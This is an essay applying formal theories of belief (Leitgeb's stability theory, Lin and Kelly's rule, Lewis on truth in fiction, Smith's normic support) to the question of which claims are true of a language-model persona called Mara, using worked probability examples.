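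Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief chooses the core for its robustness. As Douven and Rott, in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, set it out, the core's probability must stay above a level θ under every supposition that is compatible with at least one of its profiles. The most damaging supposition is that Mara fits either the least probable profile in the core or one outside it. The requirement therefore comes down to an inequality:

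weight outside the core < (1 − θ)/θ × weight of the least probable profile in the core

When θ is one half, each profile in the core must outweigh everything outside it put together.

*On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* derives the same condition by examining when the ordinary threshold rule satisfies conjunction closure. It assumes that every profile has nonzero probability and that the threshold t is above one half. Closure then holds exactly when there is a core whose total probability is the lowest that any claim at or above t has, and each profile in the core is more probable than all the profiles outside it combined. The truths are then the claims that hold in every profile in the core.

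Suppose the only open question about Mara is where she kept her light. The model gives Orkney a probability of 0.90, Shetland 0.06, and Skye and Islay 0.02 each. Orkney alone can be a core, because 0.90 is more than the remaining 0.10. Orkney and Shetland together can also be a core, because Shetland's 0.06 is more than the remaining 0.04. Orkney, Shetland and Skye together cannot, because Skye's 0.02 is not more than Islay's 0.02.

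| Threshold | Conjunction closure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.50, up to 0.90 | Holds | The core is Orkney |
| Above 0.90, up to 0.94 | Fails | Some truths jointly entail Orkney, at 0.90 |
| Above 0.94, up to 0.96 | Holds | The core is Orkney and Shetland |
| Above 0.96, up to 0.98 | Fails | Some truths jointly entail Orkney or Shetland, at 0.96 |
| Above 0.98 | Holds | Only certainties are true |

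At a threshold of 0.92, for example, "Orkney or Skye" and "Orkney or Islay" are both true of Mara, since each has a probability of 0.92. Together they entail that she was in Orkney, but that has a probability of only 0.90, so it is not true of her. A supporter who raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.92 out of caution therefore loses conjunction closure. Raising it further to 0.96 restores closure.

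Orkney alone is a more robust core than "Orkney or Shetland". If we suppose that Mara's light was not in Orkney, the probability of "Orkney or Shetland" falls from 0.96 to 0.60. This core passes Leitgeb's test at one half but not at 0.8. Orkney alone passes at 0.8 because no supposition compatible with it lowers its probability below 0.90.

Robustness is an attractive requirement for a persona because a conversation keeps adding facts about her. The claim that her birthday isn't a certain date stops being true once she gives that date as her birthday. But a truth based on a stable core stays probable as long as her later answers are compatible with the core and change the model's probabilities as supposing them would.

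### Twelve birth months

Adding the month of Mara's birth splits each of the four profiles into twelve. If the model gives every month the same probability wherever it puts her lighthouse, each Orkney profile has a weight of 0.075, each Shetland profile 0.005, and each Skye or Islay profile about 0.0017.

None of the earlier cores qualifies now. The twelve Orkney profiles still have a total weight of 0.90, but each of them has to outweigh the remaining 0.10, and each weighs only 0.075. Each Shetland profile would have to outweigh 0.04, and none does. Even a core that leaves out just one of the least probable profiles fails, because others in the core have exactly the same weight and so don't outweigh it. Closure now holds only at thresholds above about 0.9983, where a claim must have probability 1 to be true.

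Mara is no less likely to have worked in Orkney than before, and her birth month is irrelevant to whether she did. Only the description of her has become more detailed. Three evenly balanced yes-no questions would split the Orkney core into eight equal parts and leave it intact, but a fourth would destroy it. A single such question would destroy the core of Orkney and Shetland.

Any core must also contain fewer than 1/(1 − t) profiles, a limit that Douven and Rott credit to Gerhard Schurz. Each profile in the core must have a weight above 1 − t, since otherwise the claim that rules it out would reach the threshold, and the weights can't add up to more than 1. At a threshold of 0.99, a core can contain at most 99 profiles. It can therefore leave six yes-no questions open in every combination, which takes 64 profiles, but not seven, which would take 128.

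The studio's 100 independent traits, each with probability 0.97, show how little may still count as true. The only core smaller than the full set of profiles leaves out just the profile in which Mara has none of the traits. That core makes it true only that she has at least one of the 100 traits, along with whatever follows from that.

A developer could try to change the model instead of the rule. The paper on closed beliefs describes a way to revise a distribution by raising a chosen claim to the threshold and rescaling the other probabilities in proportion. If training could raise Orkney from 0.90 to 0.93 this way, each Orkney month would have a weight of 0.0775, more than the 0.07 left for everything outside Orkney, so closure would hold at a threshold of 0.93. But if the questionnaire used birthdays instead of months, Orkney would need a probability above 365/366, or about 0.997. Every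 further detail would require more training, even though the developer only wanted to settle where the lighthouse was.

### Discarding the improbable profiles

Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly have proposed a rule that handles added detail better. It discards every profile that is far less probable than the most probable one, and the remaining profiles form the core. Suppose a profile is discarded if it has less than a twentieth of the top profile's weight. When the profiles differ only in the lighthouse, the cut-off is 0.045, so Orkney and Shetland stay and the other two are discarded. Splitting all the profiles evenly by birth month divides every weight by twelve but leaves the ratios unchanged, so it is still true of Mara that she kept her light in Orkney or Shetland.

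The rule also gives a sensible result for her birthday. If all 365 dates are equally probable, it rules out none of them, so no statement such as "Her birthday is not March 3" is true.

Its result for the studio's list is more surprising. The most probable profile has all 100 traits. Each profile with one slip is about 1/32 as probable (0.03/0.97), so it is ruled out, as are all the profiles with more slips. The whole description then counts as true of Mara, although its probability is only 0.048. The studio might welcome this, because it intended the list to describe one woman. But the claim that at least one item is wrong counts as false, although its probability is 0.952. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. If each trait had a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.97, a profile with one slip would be only 19 times less probable than the one with none. That would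 not be enough to rule it out, so none of the traits would count as true.

In other cases the result is hard to accept. Suppose the model has a stock life story for Mara, which it produces with probability 0.05, and otherwise improvises one of 950 different stories, each with probability 0.001. The stock story is 50 times as probable as any improvised one, so all 950 are ruled out. Everything in the stock story is then true of Mara, although the model tells a different story 95 per cent of the time. If the stock story gives her a miserable childhood and all the others give her a happy one, it is true of Mara that her childhood was miserable.

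Douven and Rott point out that Lin and Kelly's rule allows someone to believe a claim without believing another that is at least as probable. They add that many philosophers would not mind, including those who share Nelkin's objection to beliefs based only on statistics. That defence doesn't help the stock story, because the only thing supporting it over the others is that the model repeats it word for word more often.

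### Random distributions with many possibilities

Philosophers usually illustrate these rules with three or four possibilities. Douven and Rott tested the rules with more, since a person has far too many beliefs for such small examples to be realistic. For each number of possibilities, they drew at least a million probability distributions uniformly at random and checked whether each rule led to belief in at least one claim with a probability below 1. The table gives the share of distributions that passed this check at a threshold of 0.9, which corresponds to a cut-off of 1 to 9 in Lin and Kelly's rule.

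| Possibilities | Threshold rule | Lin and Kelly's rule | Stability theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

For stability theory, the share of distributions that pass levels off near (1 − θ)/θ, which is 0.11 at a threshold of 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. Even the distributions that pass rarely allow much belief. With 1,000 possibilities, 96 per cent of those that pass do so because the least probable possibility is so improbable that a core can leave it out, and the believer can then rule out only that possibility. Douven and Rott conclude that stability theory is hardly less sceptical than a demand for certainty.

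A high score in this test isn't enough reason to recommend a rule. The threshold rule scores best, but the claims it counts as true can contradict each other, and truths like the stock story add to the score of Lin and Kelly's rule. The randomly drawn distributions also differ from a language model's. Mara's prompt makes some claims about her very probable, whereas a random distribution over 1,000 possibilities rarely has such a strong favourite. But a strong favourite on one question doesn't protect a core from all the other questions, as the birth month example showed.

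### Who chooses the questions

Leitgeb answers the problem of added detail by treating the possibilities as cells of a coarse division rather than as complete descriptions of the world. The division depends on the questions someone is attending to at the time, so a person who cares about three yes-no questions needs only eight cells. Lin and Kelly's theory depends on context in a similar way.

Douven and Rott object that people often consider more than a handful of possibilities. They mention a study that predicted dementia from only six risk factors with three levels each, which together with the outcome make 1,458 combinations. They also object that people have firm convictions even when they aren't thinking about them. Someone who contradicts an earlier statement can't excuse herself just by saying that the context was different. They think beliefs should change because of new evidence,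 and not "blow with the wind". However, they allow that we may have to accept dependence on context to solve the lottery paradox while keeping beliefs closed under logic.

The problem is more serious for a persona. Suppose one user wonders only where Mara worked, and another also wonders in which month she was born. Under stability theory with θ at 0.8, it is true for the first user that Mara worked in Orkney, but not for the second, although both have the same model and the same four lines, and neither has typed anything. A change in someone's attention can explain a change in what that person believes, but it is a poor explanation of a change in what is true of Mara.

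Lin and Kelly's rule also depends on how the profiles are divided, when some split into more parts than others. Suppose that whenever the model puts Mara in Orkney, it generates one of 400 equally probable names for her cottage, while in each of the other three places the cottage always has the same name. Each Orkney profile then has a weight of 0.00225, less than a twentieth of Shetland's 0.06, so the rule discards all 400. It then counts as true of Mara that she never kept a light in Orkney, even though the probability of this is only 0.10, just because someone included a question about the name of her cottage.

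Using the finest division would at least treat all users alike, but there is no obvious finest division, because a model can keep adding details to Mara's life indefinitely. With any very fine division, stability theory would allow belief in almost nothing but certainties, and Lin and Kelly's rule would face many cases like the cottage names.

Statistical independence is a more promising criterion. One could sort the questions into topics so that answers on one topic don't affect the probabilities on another, apply a rule within each topic, and conjoin the results. The lighthouse and the birth month would be separate topics. Under stability theory with a threshold of one half, it would be true that Mara worked in Orkney, and the month would remain open. Truths from independent topics can always be true together, so the method would never produce a contradiction, and it wouldn't matter which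 topic a user had in mind.

This method also has drawbacks. Each of the 100 independent traits would form its own topic, so the whole list would be true even though its probability is only 0.048, as under Lin and Kelly's rule. In practice, a model's answers are also rarely quite independent. If Mara's birth month were even slightly related to where she worked, the two questions would belong to one topic, and Orkney would no longer be true of her. A researcher could ignore weak relations, but would then need another threshold to decide which relations are weak enough to ignore.

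Alternatively, the questions could come from Mara's own prompt. Its four lines cover her work, her village and her manner, but not the month of her birth or the name of her cottage. The questions would then be the same for every user and wouldn't depend on anyone's attention. But a reader would have to judge which questions the lines raise, because the weights of the profiles don't determine that.

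## Truth fixed by the text instead of by frequency

Perhaps the four lines of Mara's prompt settle some of the answers as well as supplying the questions, and the weights of her profiles only indicate what the model is likely to write. Suppose she worked by the sea in 98 per cent of her profiles, because a few put her lighthouse on a lake, and was not born on 3 May in 99.7 per cent. The second claim is more probable, so it passes any threshold that the first passes. But only the first has some basis besides its probability, namely the description of Mara as a lighthouse keeper.

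### Worlds where the prompt is true

The best-known account of how a text can determine more than it states comes from Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*. On this account, a claim is true in a story if it holds in the possible worlds most like the real one among those where somebody tells the story as known fact. Badura and Berto, in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, give the example of Heathcliff's last meeting with Catherine in *Wuthering Heights*. The scene doesn't mention his clothes, but he is dressed as a country gentleman, not a circus clown, because a world with the clown costume would differ from ours more than the story requires.

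The method also works for a prompt, even though a prompt is an instruction. We take the worlds in which somebody truthfully describes a woman with Mara's name, job, village and manner, and keep the ones closest to ours. In all of them she had parents and was born on some day, but the day varies, because a world in which she was born on 3 May is no further from ours than one in which she was born on 4 May. For any given date, then, it is neither true that she was born on it nor true that she wasn't, so the birthday derivation has no true denials to join.

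Conjunction closure holds here, as with a core of profiles, because a claim must be true in all the closest worlds. Lewis's exact definition also allows for cases where no worlds are closest, only closer and closer ones. It requires some world where the story and A are both true to be closer to ours than any world where the story is true and A is false. Conjunction closure still holds under this definition. If one world meets the condition for A and another meets it for B, both claims are true in whichever of the two is closer to ours, since any world where the story is true and either claim is false is further away.

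This has the form of the unanimity rule, with the closest worlds in place of the profiles. It should therefore allow more truths about Mara, though similarity to the real world adds fewer than one might hope. Some real lighthouses stand on lakes, and a few real keepers may never have met a bad storm. One more keeper of either kind would hardly make a world less like ours. So it is not obvious that Mara works by the sea in all the closest worlds, or that she has met a bad storm in all of them.

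Lewis also offers a version that replaces the real world with the shared beliefs of the community where the story originated. Badura and Berto explain that a medieval tale can then have the Sun circling the Earth without mentioning it, and that the Sherlock Holmes stories no longer settle who won the American election of 2016. But if an opponent of the Nazis wrote a novel in Germany under their rule, this version would make Nazi racial doctrine true in the novel. It could likewise make a stereotype about old women true of Mara, even if the studio wrote her to defy it. For a persona, it is also unclear whether the community is the studio, the users or the people whose writing trained the model.

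### When an error needs explaining

In the theory of belief, Nelkin's chapter in Douven's collection generalizes her contrast between the Munich trip and the lottery ticket. Under her Statistical Thesis, it is never rational to believe a claim solely because it has a high statistical probability. A ticket holder may still believe that the ticket will *probably* lose. Silva treats merely statistical evidence as a separate problem from the lottery and preface paradoxes because the problem doesn't depend on conjunction closure. Giving up conjunction closure doesn't explain why the ticket should differ from the trip.

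The ban can't rest on intuition alone. Nagel (2018), in *The Psychological Dimension of the Lottery Paradox*, shows that philosophers disagree about which verdict is intuitive. She cites a survey by John Turri and Ori Friedman in which roughly 80 per cent of participants thought that a person considering a ticket was justified in believing it would lose, although 90 per cent denied that the person knew this. She cautions that some participants may have taken "justified" in a practical sense. McGlynn, in *Justification as 'would-be' knowledge*, defends the view that high likelihood is enough for justification, including in lotteries.

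Smith argues for treating the cases differently in *What Else Justification Could Be*, adapting an example of Nelkin's. A computer chooses its background colour at random when it starts. One value in a million gives red, and the others give blue. Smith turns it on and leaves the room, knowing only these odds. Bruce, who doesn't know the odds, walks in and sees a blue screen. Bruce runs the greater risk of error, since hallucinations and strange lighting are presumably more common than one in a million. But if he is wrong, something must explain his mistake, whereas a red screen while Smith was next door would need no explanation, because all the values are "on an explanatory par".

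Smith calls Bruce's kind of support "normic support". He ranks possible worlds by how normal they are. Evidence normically supports a claim if the most normal worlds where both are true are more normal than any world where the evidence is true and the claim is false. Littlejohn (2020) says more briefly, in *Justification knowledge and normality*, that the claim is true in the most normal worlds where the evidence is true.

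Smith imagines that Tim would get home by six every evening, but roadworks delay him day after day. In Smith's sense of "normal", which doesn't depend on frequency, Tim is still normally home by six, because each late arrival has an independent explanation.

If two claims each have normic support, so does their conjunction, because each claim holds in all the most normal worlds that fit the evidence. Smith adds that a conjunction has exactly as much support as its weakest part. This minimum rule gave absurd results for degrees of truth, but it is harmless here. In a fair lottery, each ticket wins in at least one of the most normal worlds, so the claim that a particular ticket will lose has no support. A claim and its negation also can't both have support, so the minimum rule never makes a contradiction partly true.

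For Mara, the prompt takes the place of the evidence, so a claim is true of her if it holds in the most normal worlds in which the prompt is true. A lighthouse on a lake would need some further explanation, such as a lake big enough for shipping. A whole career without a storm would also need one, such as an unusually sheltered post, but a birthday on 3 May would not. So it is true of Mara that she worked by the sea and has seen a storm, while her birthday could still be any date.

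Unlike Nelkin's reason for the ban, Smith's test can apply to the life that the prompt describes, without anyone having a belief about it.

The test depends on judgements about what needs explaining, and these can mislead. In another of Smith's examples, Sue enters a 100-ticket lottery every year. Her chance of winning fifty years running is one in 10¹⁰⁰, the same as the chance of winning a single lottery with 10¹⁰⁰ tickets. People tend to think they can rule out the fifty wins but not the single win, which Smith attributes to a bias against outcomes with a pattern. If the model is equally likely to give Mara any telephone number, one ending in 777777 may look suspicious, but it needs no more explanation than one ending in 418302.

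### Fifty guests

If evidence normically supports each of several claims, it also normically supports their conjunction, so it can support a claim that is almost certainly false. Smith invites fifty people to dinner, and all of them accept. Each is 90 per cent likely to come. If one stays away, there must be some explanation, such as a cold or a car accident, so his evidence normically supports the claim that everyone will come. If each guest's attendance is independent of the others', the probability that all fifty will come is about one in 200.

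Smith considers two responses. The first requires a minimum probability as well as normic support, so conjunction closure fails in just such cases. The second accepts that someone can be justified in believing a claim with an arbitrarily low probability. Smith leaves the choice open in this paper, but in the later version that Littlejohn states, normic support is sufficient on its own.

The first response does not help with Mara, because a minimum probability brings back the preface case even if the studio puts all 100 traits in her prompt. An account based on the text has to accept the second response, which is less of a problem for a persona than for a host. A host who believes that all fifty guests will come is probably mistaken. Someone who says that Mara has all 100 traits is describing the character the studio wrote, not forecasting how often the model will play her correctly.

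### What a ban on statistics would cost

Shearer argues in *An Unfortunate Outcome of Banning Statistical Support for Belief* that Nelkin's ban would remove many everyday beliefs. Mary says she is driving to New York for the weekend, and on Saturday a friend believes she is there. She can't be there if a truck hit her on the way, and the friend's only reason to rule this out is that such accidents are rare. Under the ban, the friend can't rationally believe there was no accident, so the friend can't rationally believe Mary is in New York. The same problem applies to the belief that a fridge is still running, which depends on there having been no freak power surge.

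One reply is that the friend never thinks about trucks and relies on Mary's word. Shearer answers with an example of two friends who have both seen a road safety documentary, Vanya the night before and Elliot five years earlier. Only Vanya thinks of a crash. They have the same evidence, so it would be strange if Elliot could rationally believe that Mary had arrived but Vanya could not.

Smith's view works better for this case. He considers a similar worry, that a healthy person might suddenly have a fatal heart attack, and replies that this would need a special explanation, whereas a lottery ticket's winning would not. A crash would also need one. He concedes that some ordinary commitments may still rule out possibilities that are merely unlikely, and thinks people should hold those commitments only with a qualification such as "probably".

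Shearer's argument doesn't threaten facts that Mara's prompt states. The prompt settles that Mara lives in her village, and so that no flood has swept it away, whereas Mary's word can't settle what happens on the road. Unstated facts are more vulnerable, such as whether Mara has ten fingers, which nothing in the prompt's four lines establishes. If the only reason to think she does is that most people do, a strict ban on such reasons leaves the question open. Under Smith's test she has ten, because a missing finger would need a story to explain it.

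The test goes too far in the other direction when the studio writes a whole town. If each of 10,000 characters has ten fingers for this reason, then by conjunction nobody in the town is missing a finger, although in a real town of that size somebody almost certainly would be. Smith notices the same consequence for heart attacks in large groups. He doesn't consider it clearly disastrous, but it is one of his reasons for staying neutral about conjunction closure.

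### An assistant without a defining text

Much of a default assistant's character comes from training rather than from a four-line description, though its developer may add instructions. If only a text can make something true of a persona, little may be true of default assistants, which are the most widely used personas.

Lewis offers some help in his 1983 postscripts, where he lets several storytellers contribute to one game of make-believe. Scrulch the dragon breathes fire even if his own tale barely mentions it, because dragons breathe fire in other tales in the same game. An assistant could similarly acquire traits from the many documents that portray assistants. But while dragon stories largely agree about fire, stories about artificial minds include both devoted helpers and murderous computers, and somebody has to decide which ones belong to the same game. Choosing the most common portrayal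 would rely on frequency again, this time in the training text.

The statistical origin of a trait is less of a problem. A child picks up an accent from the sounds that people around her make most often, and then has it. Training could likewise give an assistant a settled manner. The important question is whether the model now has such a trait or only produces the matching replies most of the time.

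### Stable dispositions and mere odds

Suppose that Mara answers complaints with a joke about the weather in 98 per cent of samples. Her prompt calls her dry but doesn't mention the weather, and a dry woman who never joked about it would also fit the prompt. A rule based on the prompt alone therefore doesn't settle whether she has the habit, although anyone who had talked to her often would count it as a fact about her. The natural reply is that the joke comes from a stable disposition, whereas an even spread over 365 dates reflects no disposition against any of them.

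The software's random draws make this reply harder to defend. A sample may lack the joke only because the software drew a less probable token. The missing joke then needs no special explanation, just like the red screen on Smith's computer. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but it also tends to give Mara one definite birthday, which would then look as settled as her humour.

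A tester could vary the conversation in ways that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the question or adding small talk first. If the birthday keeps changing but the joke still appears, the date is not a stable feature of Mara. However, the *denial* that she was born on 3 May would also hold under most of these changes, so robustness alone can't distinguish the joke from the denial.

The tester would learn more by contradicting each of them. The tester could insert a reply in which Mara gives her birthday as 3 May. If the date was open, the model should keep to it without treating it as unusual. In another copy of the conversation, the tester could insert a solemn reply to a complaint. If Mara is disposed to joke, she should soon joke again, or the model should supply a reason for the lapse, such as a death in the village. This is close to a practical version of Smith's test, since it checks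 whether an exception needs an explanation within the character's life.

The pattern of exceptions is also evidence of whether Mara's joking is a disposition. If it is, the jokes should disappear mainly in recognisable conditions, such as when a user is grieving or demands one-word answers, and return when those conditions end. Like Tim's punctuality, the habit could then belong to Mara even if most users happened to suppress it. Exceptions scattered evenly over ordinary conversations would suggest that the jokes are merely probable. A researcher could also look inside the model for something like a persona vector that controls the humour across topics. It is hard to see what in the model would correspond to not having been born on 3 May.

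None of these tests would give a clean answer. Models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so the jokes might return after one solemn reply but not after ten. If the tester sets a cut-off for how much resistance is enough and scores each trait separately, they may again accept 100 traits that no version of Mara has together. Conjunction closure holds if the tester first fixes one set of normal conditions and counts only traits that persist under all of them. But a single unexplained exception then rules out a trait, as under the unanimity rule, so the results depend heavily on which exceptions the tester is willing to attribute to something other than Mara.
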